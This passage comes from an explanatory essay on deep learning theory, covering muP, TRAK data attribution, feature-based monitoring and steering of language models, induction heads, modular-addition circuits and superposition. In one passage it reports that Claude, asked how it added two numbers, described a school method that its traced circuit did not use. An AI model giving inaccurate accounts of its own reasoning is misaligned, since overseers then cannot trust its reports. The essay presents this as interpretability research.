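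They showed the problem in a network with one input, one output and n linear hidden units, f(x) = VᵀUx. In the usual set-up, the entries of U have variance 1 and those of V have variance 1/n. One step of gradient descent changes U to U + θV and V to V + θU, where the number θ depends on the data and the error. Apart from one small term, the output for x = 1 then changes by

θ(UᵀU + VᵀV) ≈ θ(n + 1)

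This is about 101θ with 100 hidden units and 10,001θ with 10,000, so a learning rate that suits the narrow network is too large for the wide one. Dividing the learning rate by n reduces the first term to θ, but it also reduces the second to θ/n, so the first layer stops learning. muP initializes the entries of V with variance 1/n², divides the learning rate for V by n and multiplies the learning rate for U by n. Both terms are then about θ at any width.

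In transformers, the same imbalance affects the outputs and the word embeddings. With the usual set-up, the outputs grow without bound as the model widens but the embeddings do not, so a single learning rate low enough for the outputs is too low for the embeddings. The remedy depends on the training algorithm. With Adam, muP divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by the width and leaves the rate for the embeddings unchanged. muP also changes attention, in which a transformer compares positions in a text by taking dot products of vectors. It divides each dot product by the vectors' dimension d instead of √d, because training makes the two vectors correlated.

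*Tensor Programs V* then tuned small models and copied the settings to large ones. BLEU, used in the first two rows below, measures a translation's overlap with human translations.

| Large model | Small model | Result with copied settings | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-million-weight translator | 4 million | BLEU 35.33 (median) | 35.00 with direct tuning at equal computing cost |
| 211-million-weight translator | 15 million | BLEU 26.34 (median) | 26.40 with the standard settings |
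| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | Test loss 1.683 | 1.731 with the standard settings |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | about 40 million | Validation loss 1.98 | 2.03 with the original settings |

Copying the settings without muP made training diverge on both translators and on BERT, an early language model from Google. For BERT, the search covered 256 combinations of settings and used about as much compute as training BERT-large once. For GPT-3, the search used 7% as much compute as the full training run, and the resulting model performed about as well overall on the evaluation suite as the published version with 13 billion weights.

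The GPT-3 comparison is weaker than it looks because the new model and the rerun with the original settings differed in two other ways. The rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention. The new model also used higher numerical precision, because training had repeatedly diverged at lower precision, and the group lacked the resources to repeat the baseline at the higher precision. Some of the gain may come from these differences. The gain was also not uniform. On one test of predicting the last word of a passage after a few examples, the new model scored 74.7% and the rerun 77.1%. The BERT comparison has neither of these differences and is better evidence for the method.

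The theory predicts some of the method's limits. Settings that prevent overfitting, such as dropout, depend on the amount of data as well as on the model, so they do not transfer. Transfer across depth had no theoretical justification in these experiments and worked in only some transformers.

The method's usefulness is also puzzling. The small model must be wide enough for its best settings to match those of the large one, but if it behaved like the large model in every way, nobody would need the large model. The best settings must therefore stabilise at a much smaller width than performance does. *Tensor Programs V* did not explain why. Simon and colleagues cite later evidence that a few statistics of the network stabilise quickly as width grows and largely determine the best settings.

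### Did engineers need the theory?

muP does well on the questions we are asking of every model. Yang and Hu derived the scaling before anyone showed that settings transfer under it, the transfer worked on natural text, and the method depends directly on the analysis. Sceptics of deep learning theory often concede that it is the field's best practical result. They object that nobody needed the theory of infinite width to get it, since the two-layer linear example leads to much the same rules in a few lines of algebra. Engineers could also have found the rules by measuring how the best learning rate changes with width.

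The history partly supports the sceptics. On Imbue's podcast, Jamie Simon, whose research the company funds, described large teams inside AI laboratories that measure how each setting scales with every other. Such teams could probably have discovered most of muP. But researchers had long copied or retuned settings without agreeing on whether they should transfer, and *Tensor Programs V* used the linear example to explain a rule that Yang and Hu had already derived. The general theory also covers cases that the example does not, and it supports an argument that no other scaling allows transfer across width. The theory seems to have helped researchers find muP sooner, but it doesn't seem to have been necessary.

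There is less agreement about how much muP has mattered in practice. Simon said on the podcast that the transfer method "was used a lot around the GPT-4, GPT-5 era" and that versions of it are now part of how people think about scaling. He gave no documents, and he is an advocate for the theory. Sceptics say engineers tell them that academic theory of this kind has been of no use for large language models. Both claims rest on private conversations. *Tensor Programs V* lists Jakub Pachocki and Nick Ryder of OpenAI as co-authors, so the company knew of the method, but this does not show that GPT-4 depended on it. Simon and colleagues themselves write that theory plays little role in the daily practice of deep learning.

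Using muP helps interpretability only indirectly. It keeps features changing at the same rate in larger models as in smaller ones, but it does not predict which features a model will learn.

### Tracing an answer to its training data

We can also linearize a network around its trained weights instead of its random initial weights. The gradients then reflect the features the network has learned, which makes the approximation more plausible for small changes to a finished model. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a smaller dataset) is close to linear. Researchers have used this to explain a safety failure called subliminal learning. Linearization can also help estimate which training examples led to a particular output, a task known as data attribution.

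In the earlier example with two training examples, the model predicted 0.6 for a new input. If we remove the first example and refit, the prediction falls to 0, and if we remove only the second, it rises to 0.7. So the first example raised the prediction by 0.6 and the second lowered it by 0.1. We can also calculate these effects without refitting each time, by multiplying each example's weight in the prediction by the error the model would make on that example if trained without it: 0.6 × (1 − 0) for the first and 0.2 × (0 − 0.5) for the second.

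TRAK, which researchers at MIT introduced in 2023, applies this calculation to large networks. A gradient in such a network has one entry per weight, which is too many to store for every training example. TRAK therefore multiplies each gradient by a random matrix P to get a much shorter list, φ(x) = Pᵀ∇f(x; θ*), where θ* stands for the trained weights and f is the log-odds of the correct answer. Random projection roughly preserves the products between gradients, and the kernel consists of those products. The influence of training example xᵢ on the output for x is then

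φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(xᵢ) × (1 − pᵢ)

where Φ stacks the shortened gradients of all the training examples and pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer for xᵢ. As in the small example, the score is a weight multiplied by an error. TRAK averages its scores over several trained networks, because the result of any one training run is partly a matter of chance. For a language model, f can be the log-odds of the next word, and the scores then rank passages of training text by their effect on that word.

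The method has a milder form of the NTK's main weakness, because it assumes that the network would have learned the same features without the example in question. That is reasonable for one document among millions, but less so for a large group of documents that taught the model a skill. Searching the training data for passages that share words with the output takes much less compute, but such passages often look like convincing sources whether or not they had any effect. A fair comparison therefore requires removing the passages that each method selects, retraining the model and measuring how much the output changes.

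### Reading features from a network's gradients

The NTK uses gradients with respect to the weights. Gradients with respect to the input show which changes in the input the network responds to, and they turn out to be related to the features it has learned. Simon and colleagues describe a regularity that Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole, Belkin and colleagues found in trained networks and called the neural feature ansatz:

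W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ average of ∇ₓf(x) ∇ₓf(x)ᵀ

The left side shows which input directions the first layer amplifies. The right side, the average gradient outer product (AGOP), shows which input directions affect the output. Similar relations hold for deeper layers, with the previous layer's activations as the input.

For example, suppose the inputs are many independent switches, each set to +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two, f(x) = x₁x₂. This is a two-switch version of the odd-or-even rule that linear networks cannot learn. The gradient of f is (x₂, x₁, 0, 0, …), and its average outer product has a 1 in the first two diagonal positions and zeros everywhere else. The ansatz therefore predicts that a network that has learned the task uses only the first two switches.

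Simon and colleagues call the ansatz heuristic and inexact, with only partial theoretical explanations, although it often predicts the most important directions strikingly well. In the deep linear network from the previous section, it gets the directions exactly right but their relative weights wrong. The first layer carries each mode with strength √σ, so W₁ᵀW₁ gives the mode a weight of σ. The whole network multiplies the mode by σ, so the AGOP gives it a weight of σ². For modes of strength 3 and 1, the ratio of the weights is therefore 3 to 1 in W₁ᵀW₁ and 9 to 1 in the AGOP.

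Radhakrishnan and colleagues turned the regularity into a learning method, the recursive feature machine, which learns features without a neural network. It starts with kernel regression, using a kernel that depends on the distance between inputs:

distance² = (x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)

At first M is the identity matrix, so all directions count equally in the distance. After fitting the data, the method computes the AGOP of its predictions, replaces M with it and fits the data again. Directions that affected the predictions now count for more, and irrelevant ones for less. A few repetitions give a kernel adapted to the task, unlike the NTK.

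Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and colleagues have applied the method to monitoring and steering language models. They record a model's activations on texts that do and do not involve some concept, and fit a recursive feature machine that predicts the concept from the activations. To monitor the model, they apply this predictor to new activations. To steer it, they add a multiple of the AGOP eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue to the activations while the model writes. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so they also need the labelled texts to determine which sign strengthens the concept.

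The obvious alternative is a linear probe, which predicts the concept from a weighted sum of the activations, f(h) = w · h. Its gradient is w everywhere, so its AGOP is wwᵀ and the main direction is w. A recursive feature machine that learned a linear rule would therefore give the same kind of direction as the probe, but with more computation. It can do better than the probe if the concept depends nonlinearly on the activations, or if it finds a better direction from the same labelled texts. But adding a fixed direction is itself a linear intervention, so a nonlinear predictor has a clearer potential advantage in monitoring than in steering.

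This method is also less closely tied to theory than muP is. It fits its own predictor to recorded activations, so it could work even if the neural feature ansatz did not hold for the language model. The ansatz gave researchers a reason to look at the AGOP, but the case for using the AGOP on language models depends on how well it performs compared with simple probes.

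## Algorithms worked out in small transformers and sought in large ones, from 2021

A direction in a network's activations can show that the network represents a concept without showing how the network computes with it. Since 2021, researchers have worked out whole computations in a few small transformers and then looked for the same computations in language models. They have made the most progress on copying a repeated pattern and on adding numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. In both cases, researchers found the mechanism by reverse-engineering trained networks, and theories of how training produces it came later.

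### How two attention heads copy a pattern

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of activations for each position. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query and a key from the vector at each position. It compares each position's query with the keys at earlier positions, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and retrieves a weighted average of the information at those positions.

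Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, with each word as one token. In the first layer, one head attends from each position to the one before it and copies the token there, so the vector at "Dursley" also records that "Mrs" came before it. In the second layer, a head at the later "Mrs" forms a query that matches any key recording a preceding "Mrs", so it attends to "Dursley", copies it, and makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word.

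The head in the second layer is an induction head, a type that researchers at Anthropic discovered in 2021 in two-layer, attention-only transformers. One layer is normally too few because its keys depend only on each token and its position, not on the preceding token. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so it does not rely on memorised phrases.

### The case from 2022

Language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that induction heads might account for most of this in-context learning. They measured it as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, and tracked it during the training of 34 transformers. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the drop grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of log-probability), then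 stayed at almost the same value in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed in the same window, but one-layer models developed neither these heads nor the abrupt improvement.

The models' errors also fitted this explanation. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models that had gone through the change were better at completing "The Dursleys", which the text repeats, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

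To go beyond coincidence, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the job. They replaced each key with a blend of that position's key and the previous one:

kⱼ → s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

where training sets s between 0 and 1. If induction heads drive in-context learning, one-layer models should now acquire it and deeper models should acquire it sooner. Both happened. This is a real prediction, and it came from knowing the mechanism. When the group removed induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared.

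For their full-scale models they had no such removals and only about 15 snapshots of training. They called this evidence correlational and suggested a possible common cause, which was that the models might have been learning to combine layers for the first time, allowing induction heads and much else. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) gives some reason to take this worry seriously. It trained a recurrent network on artificial text. Such a network has no attention and so cannot contain induction heads, yet it went through a similar sudden transition and ended with nearly the same in-context loss as a transformer. An abrupt improvement is therefore weak evidence that a model has an induction head, unless someone also finds the head.

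### Deriving the induction head from the data

Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, studied a minimal attention-only network that classifies an item using labelled examples in its input. The network reproduced earlier findings about which properties of the data favour learning from context over memorising answers, such as burstiness, where items appear in clusters. Reddy then replaced the trained induction head with a model that has three parameters and sets the attention scores directly, as described in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025). In this model, the head appears suddenly because it needs several nested steps, each of which brings little benefit until the others are partly in place. Deep linear networks have plateaus for a similar reason. But Reddy chose the form of the head by hand, so the model explains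 the timing of the head's appearance but not why training finds it.

In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) proved that training a simplified transformer produces an induction head. Each training sequence comes from a Markov chain, in which every symbol depends only on the one before, and the transition probabilities change from sequence to sequence. The network must therefore estimate them from the sequence it is reading. An induction head does this by counting which symbols have followed the current one. If A has appeared three times, followed twice by B and once by C, then after the next A it predicts B with probability ⅔ and C with probability ⅓.

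Only two matrices are free to change. One determines which earlier position each position attends to in the first layer, and the other determines which tokens match in the second. Nichani and colleagues showed that when training starts, the pull towards attending from position i to an earlier position j is proportional to

g = average of Σ π(s′|s)/μ(s′) × P(sⱼ = s, sᵢ = s′) − 1

apart from a small error. Here π(s′|s) is the probability that s′ follows s, μ(s′) is how common s′ is overall, and the average runs over the possible chains. For the position just before i, g equals a measure of the mutual information between the two symbols, which is how much one reveals about the other.

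In an example with two symbols, each symbol repeats with probability 0.9 in half of the sequences and switches with probability 0.9 in the other half. Neighbouring symbols then have a correlation of 0.8 or −0.8. The formula gives 0.64 for the position one back, 0 for two back and 0.41 for three back. The symbol two back usually equals the current one in both kinds of sequence, so it doesn't help to tell them apart. Attention to the previous position therefore grows fastest, and the proof shows that it ends up with nearly all the weight, which forms the copying head in the first layer. When the second matrix is trained in turn, each token comes to match itself, which completes the induction head. The trained network also handles chains unlike those it was trained on.

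The proof assumes that the layers are trained one after the other on unlimited data, with all remaining weights fixed in advance. Nichani and colleagues chose the pattern of fixed weights after seeing it in two-layer transformers they had trained without these restrictions. The proof therefore explains a known result on artificial sequences, but it identifies the statistic in the data that produces the head.

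Later work has asked how such statistics affect when induction heads form. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) proves that when irrelevant material dominates a sequence, the gradient that builds the induction head grows in proportion to the number of times the relevant item appears. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* found that longer contexts delay the head. Very short contexts can also cause problems in language-model pretraining. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found weak induction heads or none when models saw only 32 tokens at a time. It also suggests a threshold between 0.1 and 0.2 for the probability that a pattern recurs, and one between 0.1 and 0.15 for the probability that the old continuation follows it. The paper calls these figures speculation, but they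 can be checked on other collections of text.

### Which heads matter in larger models

Copying explains only part of what people call in-context learning. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", a language model can answer "Lima", although neither Peru nor Lima appeared earlier. Two groups proposed that certain heads handle such few-shot tasks by producing a function vector, a compact encoding of the task. To find these heads, researchers average each head's output over many prompts for one task, insert that average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer recovers.

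Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. The top 2% of heads by each score hardly overlapped, and in seven models no head was in both groups. But the scores were correlated, with function-vector heads typically ranking around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models above a billion weights, removing only the induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing only the function-vector heads reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap widened with model size.

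The drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, however, depended more on induction heads in models with more than 345 million weights, though the difference shrank in larger models. Olsson and colleagues had used this drop to measure in-context learning, so much of the apparent contradiction comes from different definitions of the term. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reported an earlier few-shot experiment that removed the 1% and 3% of heads with the highest induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt think such removals hurt performance largely because some of the heads also carried function vectors.

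Induction heads may still help function-vector heads to form. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. One could test this directly by preventing induction heads from forming during training and measuring the effect on function vectors, but Yin and Steinhardt left that experiment to others.

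The boundary between the mechanisms is also less clear than the scores imply. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found heads that continue an abstract pattern instead of literal tokens, and noted that their outputs can be regarded as function vectors. Reliance on induction heads also varies with architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared a standard model with one that gained layers during training and one that runs some of its layers repeatedly. The latter two depended more on induction heads, especially for predicting tokens late in a long text, but in all three models, losing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than losing induction heads did.

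Researchers can find induction heads in large models with a test on repeated random tokens, and these heads do what the two-layer circuit does. However, the claim that they explain most few-shot learning, which researchers had drawn from small models and a different measure, did not hold up in large models.

### Adding on a clock

In 2022, Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported that small networks trained on arithmetic tables could answer every training example correctly and still fail on unseen ones. Much later in training, their accuracy on unseen examples rose sharply, which the researchers named grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned. The network was a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113, meaning that it gave the remainder after dividing their sum by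 113.

The algorithm is easier to follow modulo 12. Place the numbers on a clock face, 30° apart. To add 7 and 8, turn them into angles of 210° and 240°, whose sum is 450°. That is a full turn plus 90°, so the hand points to 3, and 15 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 12. A network cannot read angles directly, but it can store each number as a cosine and a sine and combine them with the usual identities:

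cos(210° + 240°) = (−0.87)(−0.50) − (−0.50)(−0.87) = 0

sin(210° + 240°) = (−0.50)(−0.50) + (−0.87)(−0.87) = 1

These are the coordinates of 3 o'clock. The network scores each possible answer c by cos(90° − 30°c), which is 1 for c = 3 but 0.87 for its neighbours, 2 and 4. To widen this gap, the network uses several clocks that run at different speeds. On a clock where each step is 150°, the correct answer again scores 1, but 2 and 4 score −0.87. Adding the scores from these two clocks gives the correct answer a total of 2 and every other answer at most 1.

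The speeds are frequencies in the sense of Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves. The transformer used five of these frequencies. Erasing them from its computations ruined its answers, while erasing all the others did no harm.

Nanda and colleagues could see that grokking was less sudden than it looked because they knew the algorithm. The network memorised the training sums first. The Fourier circuit then grew gradually while accuracy on unseen sums stayed poor. That accuracy rose only after weight decay, a pressure towards small weights, had removed the memorised answers. The network's loss, recomputed using only the five key frequencies, began to improve well before the ordinary test loss. Such a measure could give early warning of a capability that is still forming, but calculating this one required already knowing the algorithm. Mallinar and colleagues reported in 2024 that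 recursive feature machines, the kernel method from the previous section, also grok modular arithmetic, so grokking does not require a neural network.

### A formula for the weights, and for the order of frequencies

In 2023, Gromov wrote down weights that solve the task, for a two-layer network whose hidden units square their input. Take a unit with frequency ω that receives the numbers a and b as cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + ψ), where φ and ψ are arbitrary shifts, or phases. If its weight to answer c is cos(ωc + φ + ψ), its contribution to that answer is

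(cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + ψ))² cos(ωc + φ + ψ) = ½cos(ω(a + b − c)) + other terms

Squaring produces the product of cosines used in the clock algorithm. Every term except the one shown contains phases, so the other terms cancel when there are many units with random phases. The remaining term is largest when c is the correct answer. Gromov found that ordinary training produced weights of the same form. This solves for the final weights but not for how they change during training.

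Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, described how two-layer networks learn when they start from very small weights. They divide the hidden units into dormant ones, which are still too small to affect the output, and active ones. While the loss is on a plateau, each dormant unit turns independently towards the direction that best matches the remaining error. They call the strength of this match the unit's utility, U. Eventually one unit grows large enough to affect the output and becomes active. The active units then adjust together until the loss levels off again. This changes the remaining error, which the dormant units turn to match, and the cycle repeats. In deep linear networks, the same procedure recovers the one-mode-at-a-time learning described by Saxe and colleagues.

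For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues used a more general input than a 1 in a single position. Each number is a fixed pattern of p values, shifted around a ring by that number. To add a and b, the network must output the pattern shifted by a + b. Any such pattern is a sum of waves of different frequencies, each with a coefficient that gives its strength. A dormant unit of size r and utility U grows at the rate dr/dt = 3Ur², so a unit that starts at size r₀ takes about 1/(3Ur₀) to become active. A unit's highest possible utility at a given frequency is proportional to the cube of that frequency's coefficient, so the network learns strong frequencies first.

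In one experiment, p was 20 and the pattern contained three waves. The theory gives these values, with a loss of 6.56 before training:

| Frequency | Coefficient | Loss after learning it | Minimum wait for units of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.56 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.31 | 8 times as long |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 64 times as long |

The actual waits grow less steeply because dormant units keep growing during them. Training followed the predicted order, and a numerical version of the theory closely matched the timing. The theory also makes Gromov's argument about cancelling phases more precise, since six units per frequency are enough to cancel the unwanted terms exactly.

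However, the ordering does not predict which frequencies Nanda and colleagues' network would learn first, because a number encoded as a single 1 among zeros contains every frequency with the same coefficient. This agrees with a 2023 finding by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda that networks trained on a wider family of tasks used the same general algorithm, but learned arbitrary versions of it in an arbitrary order. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses gradient flow to explain why each unit still converges to a single frequency with matching phases when the coefficients are equal.

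Kunin and colleagues also train on all p² sums, so there are no unseen sums on which a network could grok. The squared units seem a less serious distortion, since networks trained with such units in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) generalised to unseen sums. But the theory covers only two-layer networks, and Kunin and colleagues concede that many real loss curves show no visible steps. The theory may not apply in those cases, or the steps may be too many and too small to see.

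### Other algorithms for the same sum

Even networks this small can learn different algorithms for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, from 2023, Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas trained small networks on modular addition and found a second method. These networks average the two points on the circle instead of multiplying cosines and sines. The midpoint between 7 and 8 o'clock lies in the direction of 225°. Doubling that angle gives 450°, which is again 3 o'clock. The midpoint also gets closer to the centre as the two points get further apart. The points for 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The centre has no direction, so the network has to rely on other frequencies for this pair.

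Small changes in the architecture or the starting weights could change which of the two methods a network learned, and some networks ran several methods in parallel. Both methods store numbers on circles, so finding the circles does not show which computation uses them. Transformers can also learn to copy in more than one way. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, a three-layer transformer reached three different solutions to one pattern-completion task.

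### What language models do when they add

Ordinary addition does not wrap around, so a language model has to compute the size of a sum as well as its remainder. Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on addition represents numbers using waves of different frequencies. It used low frequencies to approximate the size of the answer and high frequencies to determine details such as whether it was odd or even. These features came from pretraining on text. Models trained on addition from scratch used only the low frequencies and were less accurate.

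In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three language models with 6 to 8 billion weights encode a number a between 0 and 99 approximately as a itself together with the cosine and sine of 2πa/T, for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair traces a circle, which the term a stretches into a helix. Language models also arrange months and days in circles, but representing numbers also requires this direction for size. For 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 puts the final digits at 216° and 324°. These add up to 540°, which is equivalent to 180° and represents a final digit of 5. The other components show that the answer is in the nineties.

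Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a model's activations with points on the fitted helix, and the model kept much of its ability to add, so it does use the helix. They also found components that turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b, as the clock algorithm requires. But they could not isolate the step that combines the cosines and sines, so the evidence for the clock algorithm is weaker than the evidence for the circles.

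Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the same sum, 36 + 59, through Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also from 2025. They found two parallel paths that together gave 95. One estimated the size of the sum. In the other, which worked like a memorised table, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 led to an answer ending in 5. In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues had described arithmetic in other language models as a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers or the result.

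These accounts agree that language models handle the final digit of a sum separately from its size, and that finding the final digit is a small case of modular addition. They disagree about whether the models calculate it with angles or look it up. Different models may use different methods, as the small networks did. The tools may also explain part of the disagreement. The Anthropic group replaced the model's internal layers with a substitute built from features that are each active on few inputs, which might break a smooth rotation into what looks like a table of separate cases. Researchers who fit waves to the activations are likely to describe what they find as waves. The work on small networks was useful because it suggested that numbers might lie on circles, which nobody would have guessed from a model's answers, but it has not established how a given language model adds.

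Asking a model how it computed an answer does not reliably reveal its algorithm either. When the Anthropic group asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, write 5 and carry the 1. The circuit the group traced did not contain this procedure.

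## The toy model of superposition, from 2022

A network that adds numbers on a clock needs only a few cosines and sines, but a language model has to keep track of people, places, languages and turns of phrase, probably many more of them than it has neurons. Researchers often find neurons in language models that respond to several unrelated things, which they call polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the cause was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, and built a toy model to find out whether and when training produces it. They were motivated partly by safety, since anyone who could list every feature in a network could begin to rule out whole classes of harmful computation. Such a list is easy to make only if each feature has its own neuron. Barez and colleagues now count superposition among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability.

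### Compressing a list and recovering it

The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. The same matrix serves for compression and recovery, b is a list of adjustable constants called biases, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

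L = average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, this is a linear network. Elhage and colleagues adapted the analysis by Saxe and colleagues to show that its loss then behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features at full strength. The second sum is the interference, which appears whenever two directions are not perpendicular. In the linear network, interference always costs at least as much as an extra feature is worth, so the best solution keeps the m most important features and drops the rest.

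The ReLU keeps much of the interference from affecting the output. Suppose only feature i is active, with value 1. The output for another feature j should be 0, and the network computes ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ). If the two directions point away from each other, their dot product is negative and the ReLU removes it. A slightly negative bias removes small positive interference as well. Serious errors then occur mainly when several features are active at once, which seldom happens if features are rare.

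### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, two equally important features share one dimension, and W is just a pair of numbers. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. With W = (1, 0), the network reproduces the first feature perfectly and can only output a constant for the second. The best constant is the average, p/2, which leaves an expected squared error equal to the feature's variance:

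p/3 − p²/4

With W = (1, −1) and no biases, the hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Hidden value h | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (0, 0.5) | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0) | 0.25 + 0.25 |

The network makes errors only when both features are active, and then each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6. Both features are active with probability p², so the expected loss is p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

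Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower loss when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, or p < 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.031 when the model stores one feature and 0.003 when it stores both. Without the ReLU, the weights (1, −1) would give twice the loss of dropping a feature, even with the best biases.

The same comparison works for features of unequal importance. If the second feature has importance I, between 0 and 1, sharing is better when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I). For example, a feature one tenth as important as the first is worth including only if p is below 0.16.

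Elhage and colleagues compared such formulas over a range of importances and sparsities. The resulting phase diagram has three regions, in which the network drops the extra feature, gives it the whole dimension, or stores both features. They then trained ten networks at each setting and found the same three regions. The change between regions is abrupt because the best weights switch from one arrangement to another where the two loss curves cross. A similar diagram for three features in two dimensions also broadly matched the trained networks.

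These formulas compare only a few arrangements the researchers picked in advance. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the loss for every pair of weights in the two-feature case without biases. He found another solution in which both weights are about 1/√2, so each output is the average of the two features and the outputs don't distinguish them. For equally important features, the loss is also p/3 − p²/4. McGrath's calculation also showed that the loss can have two minima, and training can settle in the worse one.

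### Pentagons and other arrangements

Elhage and colleagues trained a larger version of the model to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network kept the two most important ones. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

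Each direction in a regular pentagon has two neighbours at 72° and two more distant directions at 144°. If one feature is active with value 1, the distant outputs receive −0.81, which the ReLU sets to zero, but the neighbouring outputs receive 0.31. The network reduces this remaining interference with negative biases and uses longer weight vectors to make up for the signal the biases remove.

To look for patterns in a larger network, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the group calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature occupies:

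Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. For a pentagon, the sum is 1 + 2(0.31)² + 2(0.81)² = 2.5, so each feature occupies two fifths of a dimension. As the group varied the sparsity, the values of D clustered around a few fractions, each corresponding to a geometric figure.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Fraction per feature |
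|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Some theory makes these figures plausible. If all the stored directions have length 1 and the biases are zero, minimising the interference from single active features resembles the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling electrons arrange themselves on a sphere. But Elhage and colleagues found the figures by examining trained networks, and did not derive which one a given network would reach. They also saw features jump from one fraction to another during training, with a drop in the loss at each jump, and had no theory of when the jumps occur. They thought the geometry looked "too elegant to be true" and might be partly specific to the toy model.

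*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) left a general closed-form solution as an open problem. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) claims to fully characterise the toy model's geometry by analysing the subspaces that interfering features share.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, developed an approximate theory for large networks, in which many features are active at once. They treat the interference as random noise and assume that the network stores some number of features equally well and drops the rest. Dropping a feature costs the same at any width, whereas the interference on a stored feature shrinks as the width m grows. Below a critical width, the network therefore does best to drop some features, even if all of them are equally common and equally important. The critical width grows in proportion to

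E ln(n/E)

where E is the average number of active features. With 10,000 features, of which 50 are active on average, this expression equals about 265, and the actual threshold differs from it by a constant factor.

As predicted, the trained narrow networks stored some features and dropped the rest, while the wide ones stored every feature. The threshold moved with E roughly in line with the formula. Even the narrow networks stored more features than they had dimensions, so superposition was present on both sides of the threshold. Superposition seems likely to be more general than the polygon geometry that made the toy model famous, because the theory uses only the typical overlap between directions, not polygons.

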